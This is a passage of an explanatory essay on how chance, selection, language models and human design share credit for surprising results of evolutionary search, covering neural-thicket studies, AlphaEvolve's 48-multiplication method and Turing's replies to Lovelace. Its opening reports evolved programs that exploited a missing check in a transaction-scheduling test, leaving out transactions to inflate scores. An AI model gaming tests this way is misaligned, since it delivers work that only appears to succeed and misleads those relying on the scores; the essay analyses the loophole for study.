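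The test checked that the transactions in the program's schedule were in a valid order, but not that the schedule included every transaction, so a schedule with only one transaction could pass. Oved and colleagues identified the missing check but kept the official scoring so that their results would be comparable with earlier work.

OpenEvolve's best program used the same loophole less obviously. It left out about 45 transactions from one workload, completed the other two, and scored 4,973. With 40 runs, EvoX was the only strategy whose best program scheduled all 300 transactions, and it came last with a score of 4,386.

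The loophole may also explain why AdaEvolve ranked first with a single run. Its average score was 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both of its one-transaction programs scored about 21,277, its other 38 runs averaged only about 3,900, which is below both rivals' averages. Most researchers who ran AdaEvolve once would then have seen a below-average result, while a few would have seen an apparent breakthrough.

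### The chance of seeing a rare loophole

Two of the 40 runs found the loophole, a rate of 5%. If each run independently has probability p of finding it, the chance that at least one of n runs does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.05, this chance is 5% for one run, 14% for three and 87% for 40, and it first exceeds 50% at 14 runs.

A team that does three runs would therefore usually miss a loophole of this kind, while a team that does forty would usually find it. If the second team reports only its best score, that score will probably come from the loophole. Choosing the best run is another round of selection, and it favours high scores whether or not they reflect the intended solution.

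The 5% figure is uncertain because it rests on only two finds. Its standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.6% to 17%. Forty runs would have about a 21% chance of finding the loophole at the low end of that range, and over 99% at the high end. The rate would also differ with another search strategy, language model or test.

A run that finds no loophole is weak evidence that the test has none. If three runs find nothing, a researcher can rule out, with 95% confidence, only loopholes that appear in more than 63% of runs. If forty runs find nothing, that limit falls to about 7%. Looking directly for missing checks can be more efficient. A programmer who asked whether a schedule with one transaction would pass could have found this loophole without running the search.

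## How much of the novelty comes from chance

In the transaction-scheduling experiment, the seed determined which runs found the loophole, but the test lacked the necessary check before any run began. A random draw can only produce a candidate that the search space already contains, and selection keeps it only if the score rewards it. How much chance contributes therefore depends on how common the rewarded candidates are. Almost any draw finds one if they are very common, but if they are rare, finding one depends mostly on selection or gradient descent.

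### Counting improvements around a trained model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how common improvements are close to the weights of a trained language model. They added a small random number to every weight and tested the perturbed model on a task. Their solution density is the probability that such a perturbation raises the score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

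Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for its score and ε for the random changes to the weights, drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. If δ(0.05) is 0.01, one random change in 100 raises accuracy by at least five percentage points, so random guessing needs 100 tries on average to find one. If δ(0.05) is one in 10 billion, guessing needs 10 billion tries on average, and only a search that builds on earlier gains, as cumulative selection does, has a realistic chance.

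Gan and Isola tested 500 perturbed copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share of copies that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model has to reach a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share that beat the original by at least five points also rose steadily with model size.

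The 64% and 60% include ties, so a perturbation that changed nothing would count as a success. The same amount of noise may also disturb a small model more than a large one, so part of the rise may reflect larger models' greater tolerance of noise. The densities at positive margins are better evidence because they count only perturbations that produced a gain.

Most of the helpful perturbations improved performance on some tasks but not others. Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbations on seven tasks, including maths, programming and chemistry, and found that a high rank on one task often went with a low rank on another. They measured this specialisation as 1 minus the average correlation between tasks, which is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. It increased with model size.

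### Where the variety comes from

A much smaller experiment by Gan and Isola shows how the results of random changes depend on a network's earlier training. They trained a small network to continue a curve from its first few values, then randomly perturbed it 1,000 times and looked for versions that continued a particular straight line well. They compared three kinds of earlier training.

With no earlier training, small perturbations hardly changed the network's output, and larger ones changed it but never produced a good continuation. Gan and Isola compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack. After training on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the perturbed networks produced many different continuations of the kinds seen in training, and some fitted the line better than the original network did. This is the "thicket" of the title. After training on straight lines alone,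 the network reached what they call a plateau, where it was already so close to perfect that no perturbation could help much.

The random perturbations helped only in the network trained on a mixture, so the useful variety came from the training data. The same holds for language models. When Gan and Isola applied their method to models with no pretraining, performance stayed near zero at every size.

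### Guess, keep the best and vote

RandOpt creates 5,000 copies of a model with randomly perturbed weights, scores each on 200 examples and keeps the best 50. These 50 copies then answer each new question separately, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) compares this with evolution strategies, an older method that also scores random perturbations. Evolution strategies combine all the scores into an estimate of the gradient and move the weights a step in that direction, whereas RandOpt keeps the best copies as they are.

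Gan and Isola also compared RandOpt with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods that adjust the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in five comparisons, including two in which RandOpt did worse than the alternatives.

| Model and task | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
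| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, classifying chemical reactions | 38.5 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 42.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B base model, programming | 29.1 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 40.5 |

All the methods had the same training compute budget, but RandOpt used 50 answers per question and the others used one. When evolution strategies also used 50 votes, they reached 87.9% on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B, slightly ahead of RandOpt, and 62.5% on Countdown with Llama. RandOpt was still clearly ahead on Countdown with OLMo-3, 85.0% to 75.6%.

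Some of the gain came only from correcting the format. A strict checker rejects a correct number if the model puts it in the wrong place. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B, RandOpt corrected the answer to 12.3% of problems and only the format of another 19.0%. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under the strict checker, well below the 79.8% in the main comparison, so format may account for a smaller share of the gain there.

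### Similar gains with the weights unchanged

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then tested whether they depend on perturbing the weights. Perturbing a single block of layers produced much of the improvement, so they next left all the weights unchanged. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, before it picks one. For each member of the ensemble, they added a random number to each token's logit and kept these numbers the same at every step and for every question. One member might always be slightly more likely to choose "so", and another "therefore". They then selected the best members and took a vote among them, as in RandOpt.

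With 5,000 members and the original settings, the two methods did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The random biases did significantly better in three, all on maths, and significantly worse in the other three, which involved ordering the sentences of a story or classifying chemical reactions. The biases contain no information about arithmetic, and the network computes exactly as before until its final scores.

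Voting accounts for much of the gain. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A single answer is usually wrong, but among 50 votes the right answer gets about 20 and each wrong one about 5, so the vote is almost always right. The random numbers only have to make the answers vary, which ordinary sampling also does. When Dufour and colleagues took a vote over 50 answers sampled from the unchanged OLMo-3 model, the vote scored 92.0% on Countdown, compared with 91.8% for the weight perturbations.

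Voting doesn't help when the most common answer is wrong, which happens more often with weak models. Selecting good ensemble members can help in those cases. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, sampling and voting scored 24.9%, weight perturbations 33.2% and logit biases 40.4%.

Picking the highest-scoring copy also favours lucky ones. On Countdown with OLMo-3, the best perturbed copy gained 11 points on the examples used to select it, but only 2.4 on new ones. Luck alone could produce a gap this large. If 5,000 equally good copies each had an independent 67% chance of solving each of 200 problems, the best would score about 12 points above the average. Real copies give many of the same answers, so their scores would differ less by luck. Even so, a sample of selected copies averaged 69.7% on new problems, barely more than the 69.4% for perturbed copies picked at random.

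Dufour and colleagues also found that small weight perturbations act largely by shifting the logits. A linear approximation of this shift correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which a perturbation changed the model's preferred token. They argue that the gains can be explained without useful specialists near the original weights, though such specialists may still exist. Their language experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters, well below the 32 billion at which Gan and Isola found the highest density.

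### Improved copies that need no vote

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested perturbed copies one at a time, so voting could not help. They made 300 perturbed copies of a model at each of several noise levels, kept the 20 that scored highest on 32 problems, and tested those on 64 new problems. A copy counted as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 percentage points on the new problems, which meant solving at least seven more.

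On GSM8K, the search found experts in 12 of 18 language models. On average, 20% of the retested copies were experts, but the share was 87% for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, 12% for the larger Qwen3.6-27B, and at most 3% for ten of the models. Six of the eight models above 3% were Qwen models. These shares can't be compared directly with solution density, because they describe only the best 20 of the 300 copies.

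Experts were much rarer for nine other behaviours, such as copying the input. The search found them for only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour, and never for two of the nine, answering in French and writing like a pirate.

Gröger and colleagues explain this by how wide a range of internal changes produces each behaviour. For each behaviour, they trained a change to the model's internal activity that was the same for every input, then measured how far they could scale or rotate it before it lost half its effect. Random search found no experts in the quarter of combinations with the narrowest range, but found them in 17% of the quarter with the widest.

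They also used these pushes to test whether a model already had an ability. They tried to teach four models six ways of labelling lists of invented words, such as by the number of words or vowels. A push worked only when a simple readout could recover the label from the unmodified model's activity. It could not teach vowel counting, but a more flexible kind of fine-tuning raised accuracy on that task to as much as 55%, compared with 33% for guessing. Training can therefore add new abilities, while a constant push only brings out existing ones.

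The three studies are compatible. Gan and Isola showed that helpful perturbations are more common in the larger models of one family, and that random guessing followed by a vote can compete with standard training. Dufour and colleagues showed that the vote's success is not evidence of specialists hidden in the weights. Gröger and colleagues found single copies that do better on new problems, which voting can't explain, but they found them mostly in Qwen models and on one task. They did not test whether random logit biases would produce the same experts. The random numbers themselves did not supply the ability to do arithmetic in any of the studies.

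### Random weights favour simple functions

Random weights do not make every behaviour equally likely, even in an untrained network. Consider a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 1 or −1. The unit outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and no otherwise. There are four possible input pairs, and so 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. If all were equally likely, each would have a probability of 6.25%.

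If w₁, w₂ and b come from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the probabilities are different. The unit always answers yes if b is greater than |w₁| + |w₂|, which happens 10.8% of the time. It copies the first input if w₁ is greater than |b| + |w₂|, which is equally likely by symmetry. The six functions of this kind (always yes, always no, and copying or reversing either input) have a combined probability of 65%. Eight functions that single out one of the four inputs, such as yes only when both are 1, each have a probability of 4.4%. The remaining two, "the inputs differ" and "the inputs agree", never occur, because no choice of weights produces them.

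Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) that many deep networks have a much stronger preference of this kind, with the probability of a function falling exponentially as its complexity rises. They reported clear evidence for this in networks that compute yes-or-no functions, and in larger networks that classify images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR10). They think it helps explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new data, since the patterns in real problems also tend to be simple.

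The preference depends on the design. Without b, the unit above can never give the same answer to every input, and it always copies or reverses one of the inputs. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) argued more generally that networks have no inherent bias towards simplicity. They found that this bias comes from components such as ReLU, and that other designs can favour complex functions. Any such preference among untrained networks also only partly explains a trained network's behaviour, because training changes the weights.

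### Evolution meets common forms first

Mutation has a similar bias, because many genotypes can produce the same phenotype, the form or behaviour that selection acts on. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* gives an example from the genetic code. Of the single-letter changes to ATG, the code for the amino acid methionine, one gives valine, two give leucine and three give isoleucine. If every change is equally likely, isoleucine appears three times as often as valine. The paper separates this effect from mutation bias in the narrow sense, where the physical process makes some changes more often than others. Either effect can make some outcomes more likely, and a language model that proposes mutations adds its own biases.

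RNA molecules are strings of four chemical letters that fold into shapes. There are about a trillion possible strings of length 20. According to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, the most common shape at this length arises from about 10 billion times as many strings as the rarest. For length 100, the estimated ratio is over 10^50. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* reports that some outcomes are more frequent than others in all three biological models it examined, which covered RNA, proteins and self-assembling structures.

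In *The Arrival of the Frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) found that the time until a phenotype first appears in an evolving population is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so one that is a million times rarer takes about a million times as long. A common phenotype can take over before a fitter but rarer one has appeared, because selection can only act on phenotypes that already exist.

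This may also explain some patterns in nature. The RNA study found that sampling strings at random, without selection, predicted well how often different shapes occur in living things. This doesn't rule out selection, which may favour common shapes because they tend to survive mutation: a changed string often folds into the same shape. Thompson's and Layzell's circuits similarly tended to settle where mutations do less harm.

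### Surprise without any random numbers

Langton's ant, which the computer scientist Christopher Langton described in 1986, surprises people although it uses no random numbers. It moves on an endless grid of squares that all start white. The ant turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then switches the square's colour and steps forward. Its first four steps take it around a block of four squares and back to where it started. That square is now black, so the ant turns left.

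For a few hundred steps, the ant makes small, often symmetrical patterns. The black area then becomes irregular and stays that way until about step 10,000, when the ant settles into a cycle of 104 steps that moves it two squares diagonally each time. It repeats this cycle forever, leaving a straight "highway" behind it. The diagonal and the number 104 are not apparent from the two rules, but anyone who runs them gets the same highway at the same step. Mathematicians have proved that the ant eventually leaves any limited area, but not that it always builds a highway when some squares start out black.

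Finding loopholes does not require chance either, because an exhaustive search, which tries every candidate in a fixed order, would also find them. In the scheduling task, such a search could try the schedules for a workload from shortest to longest. The first 100 would contain one transaction each, so the search would find the loophole long before it reached the roughly 10^158 complete schedules. Even if it checked every schedule and returned the one with the highest score, that schedule would still exploit the loophole, because leaving out transactions shortens the total time.

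GenProg's sorting test has the same weakness. A program that always returns an empty list is very short, so a search through all programs in order of length would find it early.

### What random numbers still contribute

Most of the problems described so far, including Thompson's, have far too many candidates for a search to test them all. It can test only a tiny fraction, and random numbers help it choose that fraction well in three ways.

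Random numbers give good coverage when the designer does not know where to look. Suppose a designer can run nine trials of two settings, only one of which matters. A three-by-three grid tests three values of the important setting, three times each, while nine random points test nine different values. Random draws also let the designer estimate how common improvements are. If 30 of 500 randomly perturbed copies of a network improve, then about 6% of such perturbations are improvements, and this estimate is equally reliable whether the network has a thousand weights or 32 billion.

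Random mutations also help a search escape from dead ends. Suppose a genotype has 100 bits and can improve only if two particular bits change together, while changing either alone lowers the score. A search that flips one bit at a time and keeps only improvements will never get past this point. If each bit instead has a 1% chance of flipping, about one offspring in 27,000 has exactly those two changes. A systematic search of all 4,950 pairs would be faster, but the designer would have to know that two changes are enough. Random mutation doesn't require that knowledge, because it occasionally changes several bits at once.

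The third benefit is independent attempts. Repeating a deterministic search gives the same result each time, but running a random search with 40 different seeds can produce 40 different solutions. The attempts can also run at the same time, because none depends on another's result. Gan and Isola used 200 processors to test 2,000 perturbations of OLMo-3 and build an ensemble that scored 70% on Countdown, all in 3.2 minutes.

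None of these benefits requires physical randomness. A fixed list of numbers would work just as well if it were long enough and had no pattern that interfered with the search. A pseudo-random number generator is a compact way of storing such a list.

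## Language models as a source of mutations

Most random mutations of a program are useless. Researchers now often ask a language model to make the changes instead, as Oved and colleagues did in the forty runs that exposed the scheduling loophole. A model trained on a lot of code can propose edits that a programmer might try, so fewer trials are wasted. The novelty of the results then depends on the model's training as well as on random numbers.

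### Rewriting, scoring and keeping

The user supplies a starting program, which may be very simple, and an evaluator, which runs each candidate and returns a score. An archive stores candidates with their scores. In each cycle, the system draws a parent program from the archive, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt that asks a language model to improve the parent. The model replies with edits. The evaluator scores the edited program, and the system adds it to the archive if it is good enough.

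*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as the source of variation and the evaluator as the fitness function. Selection works much as it does in other evolutionary algorithms, but mutation is no longer blind. Unlike subtree mutation, which ignores what a program is for, a language model's edit depends on the code in the prompt, the stated goal, the scores of earlier attempts and the patterns the model learned from its training data.

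A language model helps most when an improvement needs several edits at once. For example, one program evolved by AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a new setting called "weight_decay" in one place and defines its range about 200 lines further down. The first edit alone would probably crash the program, and the second alone would do nothing. Random mutation would very rarely make both edits in the same offspring, but a language model can write both in one reply.

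The system draws the parent and the inspirations at random, and the model then samples each token of its reply. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues also describe an option that randomly varies the wording of the prompt. If all these random choices were fixed, the model would propose the same edit every time, although rounding effects can still change the result.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

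Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in 2023. Google DeepMind (2025) describes it as the first demonstration that language models can help discover new, provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem. At least one earlier system had used a language model for mutation. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky credit Joel Lehman, who also led the collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, with starting this line of research.

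FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines. It used millions of samples from small language models, and larger models brought no benefit. AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, can evolve whole files of several hundred lines, needs only thousands of samples and works better with stronger models. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and found a better one on about 20%.

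### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. In the standard method for 2 by 2 matrices, each of the four entries in the answer is a sum of two products, so the method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes only seven, because it multiplies sums and differences of entries and reuses the results. For example, the top-right entry is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen's method gets it by adding a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂, since the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel. Each product is also used to calculate another entry of the answer.

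Strassen's method multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices by treating each as a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks. It needs seven products of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49. The standard method needs 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The saving compounds when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. Multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices this way takes five levels, which requires 48⁵ (about 255 million) multiplications instead of 49⁵ (about 282 million).

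A method with 48 multiplications corresponds to a way of splitting a certain three-dimensional table of numbers into 48 simple pieces. AlphaEvolve evolved a program to find these pieces, which starts from random ones and adjusts them by gradient descent until they add up to the table. The evaluator ran each program from several seeds and recorded the smallest number of pieces it reached and the share of seeds that reached it. Recording the share rewards gradual progress, much as the integrator did in Thompson's experiment, because a program that reaches 49 pieces from half its seeds scores better than one that reaches 49 from a tenth. The evaluator also rounded every number to the nearest integer or half-integer to make the method exact.

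The engineers started the search with a standard gradient-descent program. After 15 mutations, the program drew its initial values from a narrower range, added random noise to the gradients and the values, and penalised values far from an integer or half-integer. Some of these techniques were already well known, and the prompt included a request for solutions close to integers. Random numbers influenced which programs the language model wrote and also gave each program its starting points.

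### How new the method was

Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen's method for 4 by 4 complex matrices in 56 years. They acknowledge that earlier methods used fewer than 49 multiplications, but those methods can't be applied to blocks within blocks. A more specialised AI system had found a method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

A footnote in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), by Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, raises the more serious objection that other researchers had already announced a similar result. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (2026), the same three mathematicians add that the other researchers' method can't be written without complex numbers. They had shown that AlphaEvolve's method can be, so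 the two methods appear to be different. AlphaEvolve's method therefore seems to be new, though it may not have been the first to use only 48 multiplications.

Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers by a change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix V, (AV)(V⁻¹B) = AB, because V and V⁻¹ cancel. Such changes turn one multiplication method into another with the same number of multiplications, and the researchers found a change that leaves only fractions. This makes the method more useful for real matrices, because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, which would eliminate the saving.

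Their 2026 version is more accurate than the one that came from a language model's mutations. At each level of blocks, the bound on the rounding error grows by a factor of about 25 instead of 38, but the new version needs about 21% more arithmetic operations. The mathematicians found it partly through random walks, a conventional search method. They made random changes of coordinates that preserved the accuracy bound and looked for a version with more zeros.

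### Three hundred mutations without selection

When a search with a language model settles on similar programs, either selection or the model could be the cause. To isolate the model's effect, Gurkan and colleagues removed selection by accepting every valid program, whatever it did. They asked the model to mutate a program, then to mutate the result, and continued until they had a chain of 300 valid mutations.

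The programs use a small set of commands to steer an agent around a grid. To compare structures, the researchers replaced specific actions, directions, tests and logical operators with placeholders, so "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same structure as "if there is a hazard on the right, do nothing, otherwise turn right".

The main experiment combined 50 versions of the prompt with three starting programs, which gave 150 chains, all using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures, so over 93% of the mutations in those chains returned to a structure that had already appeared. The median chain had about 10 structures. By comparison, 150 chains of classical subtree mutation from the same three programs averaged 143 structures.

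They then ran 30 more chains for each of four prompts, all from the same starting program. The table gives the average number of different programs and structures in a chain.

| Source of mutations | Programs | Structures |
|---|---|---|
| Subtree mutation | 270 | 143 |
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
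| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |

Repeated chains with the same prompt gave similar counts, so the prompt mattered much more than the random draws in each chain. The model mattered too. In a test of seven model configurations, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 225 structures, more than the average for subtree mutation. This test used only one chain per combination of model and prompt.

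Gurkan and colleagues conclude that the convergence comes from the language model and its prompt, since subtree mutation kept finding new structures in the same programming language. The comparison isn't entirely even, because three of the four prompts asked for minor, slight or small changes, while subtree mutation can replace an entire program. With the exploratory prompt, the language model found almost as many structures as subtree mutation. The study shows that repetition is common, but not that it is unavoidable. The researchers studied only one small programming language and did not check whether programs with the same structure behaved differently.

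### Why sensible changes can narrow a search

A language model gives higher probabilities to code that resembles its training data. A single mutation by the model may move a program only slightly towards a familiar form, but the effect accumulates. Suppose the model turns an unusual program into a typical one 30% of the time, and a typical program into an unusual one 1% of the time. If a chain of mutations starts with an unusual program, the program after ten mutations has about a 6% chance of being unusual. In the long run, about 3% of the programs in the chain are unusual.

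Every change in such a chain may be valid and sensible, but if the best solution is unusual, the search seldom visits programs close to it. Random mutation is also biased towards common forms, as with the RNA shapes, because more genotypes produce them. With a language model, the bias also comes from what programmers have written before.

Selection can counteract the drift if unusual programs score higher, but can also strengthen it. If the archive keeps only the highest scorers and they all use the same approach, the next prompt contains only that approach. Selection will already have removed any unusual program that needed several more edits to become competitive.

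### Archives and novelty filters

Designers use several methods to prevent one successful approach from taking over the population. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two of them. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by features such as length and complexity, and keeps the best program in each cell. A short program that scores 5 can therefore stay in the archive even if a long one scores 8, and it may later become a parent. Island models divide the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs, so a successful approach does not spread to every group at once.

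ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system, adds a novelty filter that rejects programs too similar to earlier ones. The language model still has to produce something new. If 93% of its proposals repeat a known structure, a filter that rejects all the repeats would accept about one proposal in 14.

Asking for several alternatives at once may be more efficient than making separate requests. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *TurboEvolve* that separate requests with similar prompts can return near-duplicates, because the model has no access to its other replies. Their system asks for several distinct programs in one reply. It starts with five, then asks for two more if the archive hasn't changed for three rounds in a row, or two fewer if it has changed in all three.

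A filter that compares code may also miss that two different-looking programs use the same idea. In *SEAEVO*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the language model describe each program's strategy in words, grouped the programs by these descriptions, and drew inspirations from more than one group. This improved results on four computer-systems tasks by an average of 20.6% over the same search without these steps, though with only three runs per setting.

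### Simple baselines

These systems have many parts, some of which may not help. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. The first sends the language model the same prompt many times. The second works in generations, and each new prompt includes a random selection of programs from the previous generation that ran without errors. Neither method uses scores to choose parents, and the researcher uses them only at the end to pick the best program.

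Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sampling in generations did so on six. The table shows five of the nine problems and includes AlphaEvolve for reference, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sampling in generations |
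|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

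All four methods reached the same value on the uncertainty inequality, a small improvement on the previous record of 0.3523. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. Their restatement brought an improvement roughly 20 times as large as the earlier search had.

The prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles includes the best known result and advice to put larger circles near the centre. All three runs with this prompt reached the system's previously published result, but only one of three did with a prompt that left out the advice.

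These comparisons have limits. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and the forty-run experiment showed that rankings can easily change with more seeds. Elaborate designs may also be more useful on other tasks or with larger budgets. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system, which uses islands, beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system on six of nine problems under matched conditions. But Gideoni and colleagues found similar results in machine-learning competitions and combinatorial optimisation. They also cite later work in which a very simple system, costing hundreds of dollars per experiment, was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs.

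Thompson's circuit depended on thousands of generations of selection, but a search that uses a language model can do well without selecting parents by score. One reason is that a single reply from the model can be a complete program with its own search inside it. A program for packing circles, for instance, can try many arrangements and return the best, so much of the cumulative improvement happens while one candidate runs.

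### Dividing the credit

The language model supplies most of the content of each proposal. It can combine known techniques in ways no one has tried. The seven-model test showed that changing the model can greatly change how varied the proposals are. The model's training data also makes it much more likely to propose some solutions than others.

Sampling repeatedly from the same model and prompt produces different attempts. Independent sampling has succeeded even without evolution, but it can only produce programs to which the model already assigns some probability. In Gurkan and colleagues' experiment, sampling again with the same prompt added little variety, while changing the prompt could increase variety many times over.

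Selection determines which programs are mutated and which one is kept at the end. The final choice is essential because most proposals are not improvements. The baselines suggest that choosing parents by score adds less on many problems, at least with small budgets. It may have mattered more for matrix multiplication, where the final program accumulated changes over 15 mutations. When scores are noisy, selection can also favour candidates that scored well by chance. Gideoni and colleagues had several systems design sequences of language-model calls for competition maths, and the chosen designs lost more than 10% in accuracy on a new set of questions. A plain majority vote lost only about 5% and did better than all of them.

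People also deserve part of the credit, because they state the problem and write the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The credit can't be divided into separate shares, because a better problem statement makes every proposal more useful. For the 48-multiplication method, engineers wrote the evaluator and the first program, the language model improved the program, and gradient descent, starting from a random draw, produced the numbers that make up the method.

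## Does a designer's surprise show a mind in the machine?

Engineers, language models, selection and random draws can all share the credit for an unforeseen result. Some observers would add another candidate, a mind in the machine itself. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The designer did not specify the behaviour.
2. The designer cannot predict or explain it.
3. So the system originated the behaviour.
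4. So the system has a mind.

The argument draws a conclusion about the machine from facts about the designer. Thompson's tone circuit is a good test case, because nobody specified its wiring or has fully explained how it works.

### Unspecified, unpredicted and unexplained

Machines often behave in ways their designers did not specify, but that alone is little evidence of a mind. A door can squeak without the carpenter having specified it. Designers of evolved and trained systems deliberately leave far more unspecified, but they still choose how candidates are scored and which candidates are possible.

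Predicting a behaviour is also different from explaining it. Someone who has watched the finished tone circuit can predict its output for either tone without being able to explain how it distinguishes them. Nobody expected the transaction scheduler's score to be four times higher than any before, but anyone who reads the winning program and the test can explain the score in a sentence.

In *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, Marks (2022) makes the same distinction. He accepts that programs often produce results nobody anticipated, but in his view a result is creative only if the programmer still can't explain it afterwards. By that standard, most loopholes found by evolutionary searches aren't creative, because the experimenters worked out what had happened.

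### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

The best-known argument against machine originality is that machines do only what their designers order. Ada Lovelace made it in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

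Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave several replies to Lovelace. He agreed with Hartree that she had no evidence of machines that could learn, but that this did not rule them out. He also argued that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that originates things, if such a machine is possible.

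A variant of the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work had not come from something a teacher taught them, or from following well-known principles.

Turing rejected the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he calculated carelessly. He might assume that two voltages were equal, forget the assumption, and then be astonished by the result of the experiment. These surprises refute the claim, but they came from his own haste, so they are no evidence of a mind in the machine.

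Turing expected a critic to say that his surprise at a machine came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. That is true, but a book can surprise its reader without having a mind, so surprise alone does not show that a machine has one.

Turing used surprise only to answer an objection. His proposed evidence for machine thinking was the imitation game, now usually called the Turing Test, in which an interrogator asks typed questions and tries to tell a machine from a person.

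### Turing's child machine

Turing also suggested writing a simple program that resembles a child's mind and then teaching it. He expected the first attempts to fail and compared the process of improving them to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a suitable change instead of waiting for a random one. In systems such as AlphaEvolve, a language model now does much of the work of proposing changes.

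Turing thought it "probably wise" to include a random element in a learning machine, because it helps in searching for solutions. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A systematic search starts at 51 and counts up, while a random search picks numbers at random until one works.

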